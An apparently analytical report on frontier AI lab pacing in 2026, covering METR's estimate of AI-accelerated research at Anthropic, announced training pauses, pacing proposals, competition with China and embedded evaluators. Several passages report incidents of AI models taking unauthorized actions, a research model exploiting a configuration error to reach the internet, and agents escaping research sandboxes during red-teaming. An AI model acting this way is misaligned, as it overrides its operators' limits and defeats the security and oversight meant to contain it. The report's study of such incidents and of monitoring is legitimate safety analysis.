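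Four labs observed for less than three months are too small a sample to separate the effect of the statements from other pressures, such as the June export-control order and Anthropic's share sale. Labs can also release models faster because their tools have improved. OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself." If AI shortens the work of building a model, gaps between launches will shrink even for a lab that ignores its competitors.

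Comparing days of testing across models is fair only if each model differs from its predecessor by about the same amount, because a small update might reasonably need less testing than a new generation. The version number doesn't indicate the size of the change, since a lab can put a year's work into one large release or four small ones.

### What METR measured inside Anthropic

The best public evidence about the speed of progress itself is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic invited the study earlier in the year, before Amodei called for a slowdown.

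The METR team, equal to about two and a half full-time staff, worked from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on computing power, staffing, AI use and Anthropic's unreleased models. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the work, according to Bot Mutiny. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models themselves. The study therefore relied on records and interviews and did not test the models' safety.

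The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. METR compared how quickly Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. Thomas illustrates the comparison with made-up numbers in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*. If the index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30, the pace has doubled.

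METR's main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well, according to Brinsa. METR's overall judgment also drew on non-public evidence. Most of the team settled on a doubling, but METR said that 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not surprise it.

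METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it by October 2026. On that guess, if Anthropic's rate of progress rose from 1 to 2, it would be about 1.2 without AI's help. METR thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause.

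In informal Slack polls, employees gave a much higher figure for their own work. They said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The two numbers needn't conflict, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait a week for the result. If half the time needed to build a better model went on work that AI made 12 times faster, and the other half didn't change, the whole process would be only about 1.8 times as fast.

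METR found no bottleneck likely to stop further progress over the next 12 months, though its view changed several times as it received more information. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* takes this as a sign that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. METR made the more limited claim that people still did most of the research with AI's assistance, although there were signs that models would soon contribute more on their own.

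### How solid the doubling is

Several critics accept that progress sped up but dispute how much or why. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-time jump in ability. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), allowing for such a jump cuts the estimate to about 1.4. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump plus a smaller lasting change, to 1.63 times the earlier slope, also fitted well. Under these readings, Anthropic would still be progressing faster than before, but less than twice as fast.

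The researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the benchmark scores were only the part Anthropic allowed it to publish. That is a fair defense of METR, but readers have to trust evidence they can't examine. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

The acceleration may instead reflect Anthropic catching up with OpenAI. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not do so until late 2025. Anthropic may have learned to do on a large scale what OpenAI had done a year earlier, in which case AI's help with research would explain less of the change.

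METR's comparison gives this idea some support, because its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included every developer's models. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. If Anthropic was only catching up, its progress should settle at the new rate, whereas if AI is driving that progress, the rate should keep rising as the models improve. METR saw some hints of a further rise, but a year of data is too little to tell.

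The scores also cover only well-specified tasks that a computer or an answer key can grade, and progress on messier work may have been slower. But the index can also miss real progress. Rodriguez reports that AI's mathematics scores had not started rising much faster even as models solved famous open problems.

None of these estimates measures rivalry. METR studied one company and didn't compare it with a similar lab that faced less competition, so the study can't show whether Anthropic would have moved more slowly without OpenAI and Google. It also doesn't show that the September statements failed, because only the last seven weeks of the study came after them and the models it covered were already well advanced.

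### What Anthropic kept out of the report

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal," as METR puts it.

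Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give other labs "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason concerns safety, but both apply only because Anthropic has competitors. Rivalry here reduced what an independent evaluator could tell the public, which is an effect on safety practice that outsiders can document.

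Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed that one of its team members had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticized redactions.

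The findings mattered for a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to monitor its AI development more closely. In a public report in August, the company said AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2." But in the private version, it said it was plausible that it had passed that level, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators, according to Brinsa.

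METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said in a filing for its share sale that it has crossed the threshold and is evaluating what follows. An outsider with access to the private figures was able to question the public summary within months, which supports Amodei's case for embedded evaluators.

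### Why launch dates miss internal progress

A lab's releases can slow down while its internal progress speeds up, or the reverse. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October 2026. METR dated internal models by when most of Anthropic's staff could use them. A model can start helping to build its successor on that date, even if the lab never releases it.

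dprkay reads METR's graph as showing that Anthropic's score has been rising by about 29 points a year. At that rate, it would rise about 5.5 points in the 69 days between the last two Mythos releases. If Anthropic had skipped one of those releases and waited 138 days, the public would have seen half as many launches and a jump of 11 points, while the models inside the company improved just as fast. Musk's suggestion that labs could withhold new capabilities from the public would have the same effect.

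More frequent releases can also make progress look faster in the data even when it isn't, according to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. Epoch AI corrects for this by filling in the days between record-setting models with a straight line, so that a lab gets no credit just for releasing its work in smaller pieces.

Faster internal progress also leaves less time to test each gain in capability, even if a lab doesn't shorten its testing period. If capabilities improve twice as fast, they advance as much in four weeks as they used to in eight. A lab that still tested for four weeks would have half as long to examine each gain, and its staff might already be using a better model by the time testing ended.

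## When a lab held back, and what its rivals did

Delays that a lab announced and explained are better evidence that it slowed down on purpose than launch dates, which can't show intent. Even so, the lab chose what to disclose. Each case below is an example of unilateral restraint, meaning that the lab acted without a public promise from any rival to do the same.

| Lab and date | What it held back | Stated reason | Cost to the lab | Who could check | What rivals did |
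|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | The first Claude, for nearly a year | To avoid speeding up AI progress | The chance to launch before ChatGPT | Nobody outside, at the time | OpenAI launched ChatGPT |
| OpenAI, summer 2025 | An open-weight model, until August | More safety tests | Not stated | Nobody outside | Moonshot released Kimi K2 |
| Anthropic, February–June 2026 | General release of Mythos, for about four months | The model's hacking ability | Part of its lead | Partners who used the model | OpenAI released GPT-5.5 |
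| OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking ability | "Great cost and delays" | METR and Redwood Research, in part | Anthropic said it needed no such pause |
| Anthropic, July–August 2026 | Hacking tests and riskier training, for up to several weeks | Its own incidents | Product teams stopped adding features | METR, in a planned review | OpenAI had already paused some work |
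| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and internal use of its best models, for 11 days | A model got onto the internet | "A real competitive cost" | Nobody had verified the fixes by late October | Anthropic released Opus 5.5 |
| Anthropic, November 2026–January 2027 | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Security and alignment | Possible loss of revenue and position | Embedded evaluators, if they have access | Too early to tell |

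### Delays before 2026

OpenAI set a precedent in February 2019, when it announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version for most of the year. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Amodei led the team that built the model, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, made the public case for withholding it. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, though nobody knew that at the time.

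Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In March 2023, the company explained that it had not wanted to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it began offering Claude once public models had nearly caught up. OpenAI had already launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The Atlantic reported a year later that, shortly before that launch, word had spread inside OpenAI that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If OpenAI hurried for that reason, it was racing against a product that Anthropic had decided not to sell. Keeping a delay secret avoids advertising a new capability, but it also prevents competitors from responding by holding back too.

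Google was holding back its own chatbot, LaMDA, in the same period. In December 2022, its managers told staff that errors would damage Google's reputation more than a startup's. Two months later, Google announced Bard, which was based on LaMDA. The technology hadn't become much safer in that time, so ChatGPT's success is the most likely explanation for the change.

OpenAI's open-weight model is a less clear case. In July 2025 Altman postponed it for a second time, saying the company needed more safety tests because nobody can recall a model's weights after release. Earlier that day Moonshot had released Kimi K2, which beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several coding tests, according to a TechCrunch report that Liberal.gr carried in Greek as *Νέα αναβολή για το μοντέλο GPT-5 με εντολή Άλτμαν*. The head of OpenAI's open-model team said he wanted a model the company could be proud of in every respect.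 OpenAI may therefore have wanted a stronger model as well as a safer one.

Meta and xAI offer weaker comparisons. Meta postponed its largest Llama 4 model in 2025, but The Wall Street Journal attributed the delay to doubts about whether the model was good enough. In July 2025 xAI briefly stopped its chatbot Grok from posting text on X after it praised Hitler, and launched Grok 4 the next day. xAI was repairing a product already in use, and this didn't delay the new model.

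### Claude Mythos

Anthropic had trained a Mythos-class model by February 2026. In April it gave the model to a small group of partners, and in June it released a version with stronger safeguards to the public. Amodei described the wait in an October post on X, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026) reports. He was answering Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had accused Anthropic of trying to win the race to superintelligence.

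Anthropic said Mythos could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, so selling it to the public would have let attackers exploit those flaws before defenders could fix them. Under Project Glasswing, it gave the partners access so that they could find and fix the flaws first. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, believed the company's account of the danger, partly because it had demonstrated real bugs and large technology and security firms had agreed to take part. Those firms could check what the model did, but they couldn't know when Anthropic would have released it otherwise.

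Amodei wrote that by delaying, Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." That estimate may be a little generous to Anthropic, because it would have spent some of the four months on ordinary testing. A large model is also expensive to run, so a company with limited computing power has a commercial reason to restrict who can use it. Anthropic's stated reason still fits the facts well, since one would expect a lab worried about hacking to limit the release to companies that repair software.

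OpenAI went ahead with the release of GPT-5.5 on April 23, just over two weeks after Anthropic announced the restricted release of Mythos. OpenAI did limit its launch of GPT-5.6 that summer, but more likely because of the government's freeze on Anthropic's models than to copy Anthropic's precaution.

### After the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI described its slowdown on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, the company stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on any task where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. As of August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI had concluded on August 7 that Astra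 might have critical hacking ability, and many training and testing jobs involving Astra remained paused until they met stricter security rules.

OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. A lab with a fixed number of chips that uses 1 unit of computing power on monitoring for every 5 on research has a sixth less for research, even after training resumes.

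Anthropic did not appear to match this restraint at first. On August 14 it said the safeguards in its risk report made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on September 1 it revealed that it had paused some of its own work after the three incidents it disclosed in July. It had stopped outside hacking tests on unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests, and suspended the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

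These pauses followed Anthropic's own incidents, and the company said it needed the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments. The pauses are therefore poor evidence that Anthropic was copying OpenAI. The two labs disclosed similar accidents in the same month and responded in similar ways.

The employees' July letter is another possible explanation for the pauses. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Roon, a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, asked whether the pauses were a success for the letter, and that some others in the industry gave it credit. The letter may have made it easier for managers to justify stopping work, but both companies can point to specific faults that they would have had to repair anyway.

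Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the temporary changes were a good first step, but the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. A competitor can't plan around a pause it learns about weeks later from a blog post that omits some start and end dates.

### OpenAI's September pause

In September, a research model at OpenAI exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, so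 the pause also helped people outside OpenAI.

OpenAI resumed training on October 1 and said the pause had lasted 11 days, which puts its start around September 20. But the Associated Press reported, in KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, that the decision came within hours of a September 25 disclosure about agents behaving unexpectedly on federal websites. The public record doesn't settle when the pause began. OpenAI may have stopped the work several days before it told anyone, or the press may have confused the announcement with the decision.

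Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on September 22, two days into the pause by OpenAI's count but before the public knew about it. Anthropic gained ground, though it may not have been trying to exploit the pause. OpenAI later said it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, and cited this pause as an example.

Outsiders could check only some of OpenAI's work. METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in its monitoring but had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

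### Anthropic's postponed training run

Anthropic disclosed its longest training delay in its prospectus of October 26. The company said it had recently delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its model weights and other intellectual property from theft. It warned that such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to a Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times, *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

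On November 30, in a second essay on pacing, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its security and alignment by then. He added better alignment as a reason for the delay and said no safety incident had caused it. Smaller research projects continued, so Anthropic would recover some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

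Anthropic had meanwhile moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also begun requiring its most sensitive models to run on computing clusters with tightly restricted access, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It was holding back the general release of some newer frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse.

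Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. His description is reasonable if the next model does arrive six weeks later, since Anthropic would lose half of a three-month lead. But the company keeps selling its existing models, so the delay would mostly hurt it in 2027, when customers have to wait for the next one. The delay also frees computing power that Anthropic can use to serve customers or run smaller experiments.

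The announcement surprised some readers of the prospectus. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz had understood Anthropic to be telling investors that it would admit embedded evaluators unilaterally but would slow down only if the whole industry did. He also read its business plan as depending on AI that helps build better AI, without which Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic had also told investors it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to compete. A six-week delay fits that plan, but a long one would be hard to reconcile with it.

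### The 14-day rule

Anthropic's second voluntary step is to wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security researchers can use the model during that time if Anthropic judges it safe for internal use. Amodei calls this an experiment and wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

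The wait is meant to give people time to study a model before it helps build its successor. Researchers can continue capability research with the previous model in the meantime. How much the wait slows them depends on how often new models arrive. Before September, Anthropic released Mythos models about every 74 days. If it also finished models at that rate, a 14-day wait would keep the newest one out of capability research 19 percent of the time, and a 60-day wait 81 percent. With a 90-day wait, each model would have a successor before researchers could use it for capability research. The 14-day wait is mostly a trial of whether the rule can work.

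### What outsiders can verify

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough to proceed. The 14-day rule has the same weakness, because the company decides which research counts as safety work and hasn't said that anyone will check or publish its records.

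The post concedes that Anthropic probably did delay something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus is much better evidence than the essay, but it gives only the delay's approximate length and omits the original start date. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. If they could read the computing schedules and job records, they could supply the missing details and confirm both the delay and the 14-day wait without revealing trade secrets.

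The blog post also calls the timing suspicious, because the essay came eleven days after Anthropic's stock market debut. The company's shares rose about 7 percent that morning, but index funds had to buy the stock that day because it was joining a set of global indexes. The rise is therefore weak evidence that investors thought the delay would cost the company little. Anthropic had also disclosed the delay as a risk before the share sale, which a company mainly interested in its valuation might have preferred not to do.

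### What Amodei and Altman propose

Hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and Brockman. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control of the future, and asked other frontier labs to make the same commitment, as News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. The statement came out on ChatGPT's fourth birthday, eight days after OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a similar argument, so Altman and Brockman could have planned it without knowing about Amodei's essay.

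| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| Main limit | A wait before a new model helps build the next, and safety standards that rise with capability | Limits on how far AI may surpass people, revised as safeguards and people's abilities improve |
| When it applies | Training, internal use and public release | Before a lab's models pass each capability threshold |
| Who enforces it | A government agency that can block training or release | Left open |
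| Steps already taken | Postponed pretraining, the 14-day rule, embedded evaluators | The September pause, published data on its models' progress |

OpenAI would base its thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. To pass the first threshold, a lab would mainly have to show that it could still monitor its models.

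A single number such as perplexity would be easier to agree on than a general judgment of how intelligent a model is. But Pachocki accepts that labs' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to a TechCrunch report carried in Greek in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A lab could therefore use such techniques to make its models much more capable without crossing the threshold. OpenAI also calculates its published scores with internal code that outsiders can't check.

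Amodei's plan is more specific about enforcement. He would require a risk assessment when a lab starts training a new frontier model and when its own staff start using it. The government or organizations it licensed would conduct tests and audits. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and states could add stricter rules in most areas.

A 37-page draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress was much weaker. According to Tech Trenches, which relied on reporting by Politico, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state safety rules, though an Anthropic policy official said in October that the company would change that part. The essay may reflect a real change of position,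 and a bill based on it would be the best evidence of one.

Both plans are meant to let labs take precautions without falling behind their rivals. OpenAI argues that common standards would make this possible, and Amodei argues that only a law can make every lab comply. They have not agreed on what to measure or who should stop a lab that breaks the rules, so neither company's proposal specifies how long the other should hold back.

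### Whether slowing down gives China the lead

In December 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk concluded that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the US lead than many people think. It was examining the claim, common among critics of restraint, that a US slowdown would only let Chinese labs catch up. It argued that Chinese labs depend heavily on following American ones. Besides distillation, they can use methods that US labs have already proved and buy training data more cheaply a few months later.

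The estimate starts with Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by about seven months on average. (Epoch AI's four-month estimate, given earlier, compares open models with closed ones.) The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, calculated that the top US labs should lead by about 13 months on past trends, because they have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs. It estimates that distillation lets the Chinese labs make up about 6.5 of those months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch AI measured.

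If US labs held back every new model for an extra six months, Chinese labs would have to wait about six months longer to learn from each one, so the gap between US and Chinese labs may hardly change. It might even grow, because US labs could still use the models internally. Because of that internal use, ChinaTalk does not count a release delay as pacing.

Limits on computing power would shrink the US lead, but perhaps by less than people expect. If having sixteen times as much computing power adds 13 months to the lead, each of the four doublings adds a little over three months. At that rate, US labs that gave up half their computing power would lose about three months. They could lose more if Chinese labs obtained more chips in the meantime.

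These figures rest on several assumptions. The Institute for Progress had little evidence on how much distillation helps, and calibrated its estimate partly on experiments by the Chinese lab DeepSeek. ChinaTalk also assumes that Chinese labs don't use each chip better than US labs do, arguing that labs with more computing power can run more experiments and that Chinese innovations spread to US labs too. But a shortage of chips gives a lab a strong reason to economize, and if Chinese labs are more efficient than ChinaTalk assumes, they depend less on the United States than the figures imply.

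Better defenses against distillation also complicate the argument. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the safeguards keep working, the US lead should grow toward 13 months, leaving more room to slow down. But Chinese labs would then be advancing mostly on their own, so each month of US delay would shrink the lead by closer to a full month.

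Coding may be an exception, because a model has to send its code and commands to the customer's computer, and Chinese labs can learn from those even when they can't see the model's reasoning. In September, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a distillation campaign of 151 million exchanges that targeted software engineering and other long tasks. If US labs delayed a release, Chinese labs would lack the newest examples in the field where following US labs appears to help them most.

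None of this protects a single US lab from its American rivals. ChinaTalk's scenarios have US labs slowing down together, whereas Anthropic postponed its training run alone. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The releases show how quickly a lab that waits alone can face new competition, although Google must have started work on the models long before Anthropic's announcement, so they aren't evidence that it exploited the delay. The claim that restraint loses the lead is stronger for one company than for the United States.

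### What caused the delays

Incidents and security flaws explain the pauses from July to September 2026 well. The labs stopped the kinds of work that had gone wrong, added monitoring, and resumed most of that work. Mythos and Astra are slightly different, because the labs held them back after finding that they had dangerous abilities. OpenAI would have had a reason to delay Astra even without the Hugging Face incident.

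Anthropic's postponed training run is the best candidate for a case where talks among rivals encouraged restraint. The company decided on the delay in the autumn, after Amodei's appeal and weeks of private discussion with OpenAI and Google, and he presented it as a first step toward the rules he wants for everyone. But in the prospectus, Anthropic attributed the delay to the risk of theft. Moving a large training run to more secure computers takes time regardless of what competitors do, and no public evidence shows that OpenAI or Google offered to delay anything in return.

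A shortage of computing power is harder to rule out, since a lab can improve its security while it waits for chips. Evaluators will learn little from the start of pretraining in January about which reason mattered most unless they can also see what chips Anthropic had available in November.

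## Whether labs copy one another's safety commitments

Amodei presented Anthropic's postponed training run as a step toward rules for everyone. Much of its value therefore depends on whether other labs follow. He is counting on what he calls a race to the top, in which a lab gains recruits, customers or good press by adopting a safer practice, and its rivals then adopt it to avoid losing out. But labs can copy exceptions as easily as precautions. Since 2023 they have probably done some of both, and the clearest written evidence that competition changed a safety commitment comes from a lab that loosened one.

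### How the race to the top is supposed to work

Amodei gave his fullest account of the idea in his second essay on pacing. Anthropic publishes safety techniques that anyone can use and tries to show that careful practices are compatible with commercial success. He writes that when a few new hires tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in that practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

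He also admits that the strategy conflicts with itself. A leading lab can do more to raise its rivals' standards, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September, was more critical of the strategy. According to Fortune (2026), he said Anthropic's staff were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. A lab that thinks it needs the lead to set an example will find it hard to take any precaution that would let a rival overtake it.

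Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies that copied them. He adds that people underestimate the effects because they are often implicit. That may be true, but it makes his theory hard to test, because a lack of visible copying wouldn't count against it.

The theory would gain support if a lab adopted a practice soon after a rival did and before any government asked for it, and if documents or testimony from inside the lab mentioned lost recruits, customers or press. The lab would also have to copy the expensive parts and keep them after the publicity faded. The theory would lose support if labs acted mainly to meet government deadlines, copied the name of a practice without its substance, or abandoned it when the lab that introduced it did.

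### How safety policies spread

Frontier safety policies are the usual example of labs copying one another's commitments. When Anthropic explained its 2026 rewrite of its policy, it said it had hoped the first version would encourage other companies to introduce similar ones. Obsolete describes that version as the first of its kind and notes that other leading companies followed. The timing is consistent with copying, but governments were active in the same months, so copying may not be the only explanation.

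| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House and seven companies | The companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised to test models before release |
| September 19, 2023 | Anthropic | Published its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| October 2023 | UK government | Asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit |
| December 18, 2023 | OpenAI | Published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework |
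| May 17, 2024 | Google DeepMind | Published its Frontier Safety Framework |
| May 21, 2024 | Sixteen companies at the AI summit in Seoul | Promised to publish such policies by the next summit, in February 2025 |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI | Published theirs, xAI's as a draft |

Imitation probably explains some of OpenAI's decision. OpenAI published its framework 90 days after Anthropic's and used the same basic structure: test for dangerous capabilities, sort the results into levels, and require stronger safeguards at each level. But OpenAI had announced the team that would write it in late October, days before the British summit and while the UK government was asking labs for their policies. Either Anthropic's example or the government's request would have been enough to prompt the decision. OpenAI has never said that it was losing recruits to Anthropic over the matter.

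Government pressure explains the later dates better than competition for researchers does. Google DeepMind published its policy four days before the Seoul commitments. Meta and xAI waited until the February 2025 deadline, about 17 months after Anthropic's policy, although they had been competing for the same researchers all along. If losing recruits had been the main pressure, they should have moved sooner. Anthropic had already shown that a lab could write the kind of document governments were asking for, so its example may have worked mostly by giving officials something to demand.

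Staff moves between labs are a weaker explanation. Jan Leike, for instance, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic after both companies had published their policies. A shared adviser is more plausible, since two labs that take advice from the same evaluator can end up with similar policies without copying each other. METR, whose founder Beth Barnes had worked at OpenAI, tested both GPT-4 and Claude for dangerous abilities in early 2023, when it was part of the Alignment Research Center. That September, it promoted this type of policy to the whole industry.

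Having a policy also doesn't mean the policy is good. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, the Chinese lab DeepSeek and the French lab Mistral. Since the previous edition, xAI had fallen from fourth place to seventh, while Meta had risen from sixth to fourth. The institute campaigns for stricter AI rules, so its grades aren't neutral. Still, xAI and Meta hire from the same labor market, and their moves in opposite directions are hard to explain if that market raises safety standards at every lab. Mistral's last place is just as hard to explain if regulation alone raises standards, because Mistral is based in the European Union.

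### Embedded evaluators, promised and delivered

The promise of embedded evaluators spread much faster. Two and a half hours after Amodei published his September essay, Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Recruits can't have caused that, since none had time to turn OpenAI down over it. Public attention is a better explanation, along with the Hugging Face attack, which had left OpenAI with a greater need to prove itself than any other company. The companies had also been talking privately for weeks. OpenAI already had experience with outside testers, and the variety of that work was part of why the Future of Life Institute had ranked it first for risk assessment in July.

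Amodei didn't rely on copying alone either. In the same essay, Amodei called on governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's pledge.

Anthropic started first. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published 33 days after the pledge, announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. OpenAI announced its program on November 16, 65 days after Altman's reply. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The most detailed public terms are those for METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI.

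| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Substantive talks only with pre-approved staff, unless OpenAI is brought in |
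| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions | Two public reports, from which OpenAI can ask to remove confidential material |
| Right to object | METR can publicly question a redaction | Apollo can explain how redactions and limits affected its conclusions |

*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, describes METR's terms, which are close to what Amodei promised, at least on paper. Anthropic's other evaluators have much less freedom. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest. SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic has also brought in Accenture, a consulting firm that is also its business partner.

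OpenAI's program is narrower. METR will examine misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities, but only within that run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers but will publish some findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says this looks a lot like contract work. He praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the program falls short of what Altman promised.

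The rules about staff are the most serious restriction. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If an engineer were the only source for the fact that a manager shortened a test, Apollo couldn't publish it without OpenAI's confirmation.

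OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly is essential. That right is valuable because it at least lets readers know which claims to be suspicious of when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

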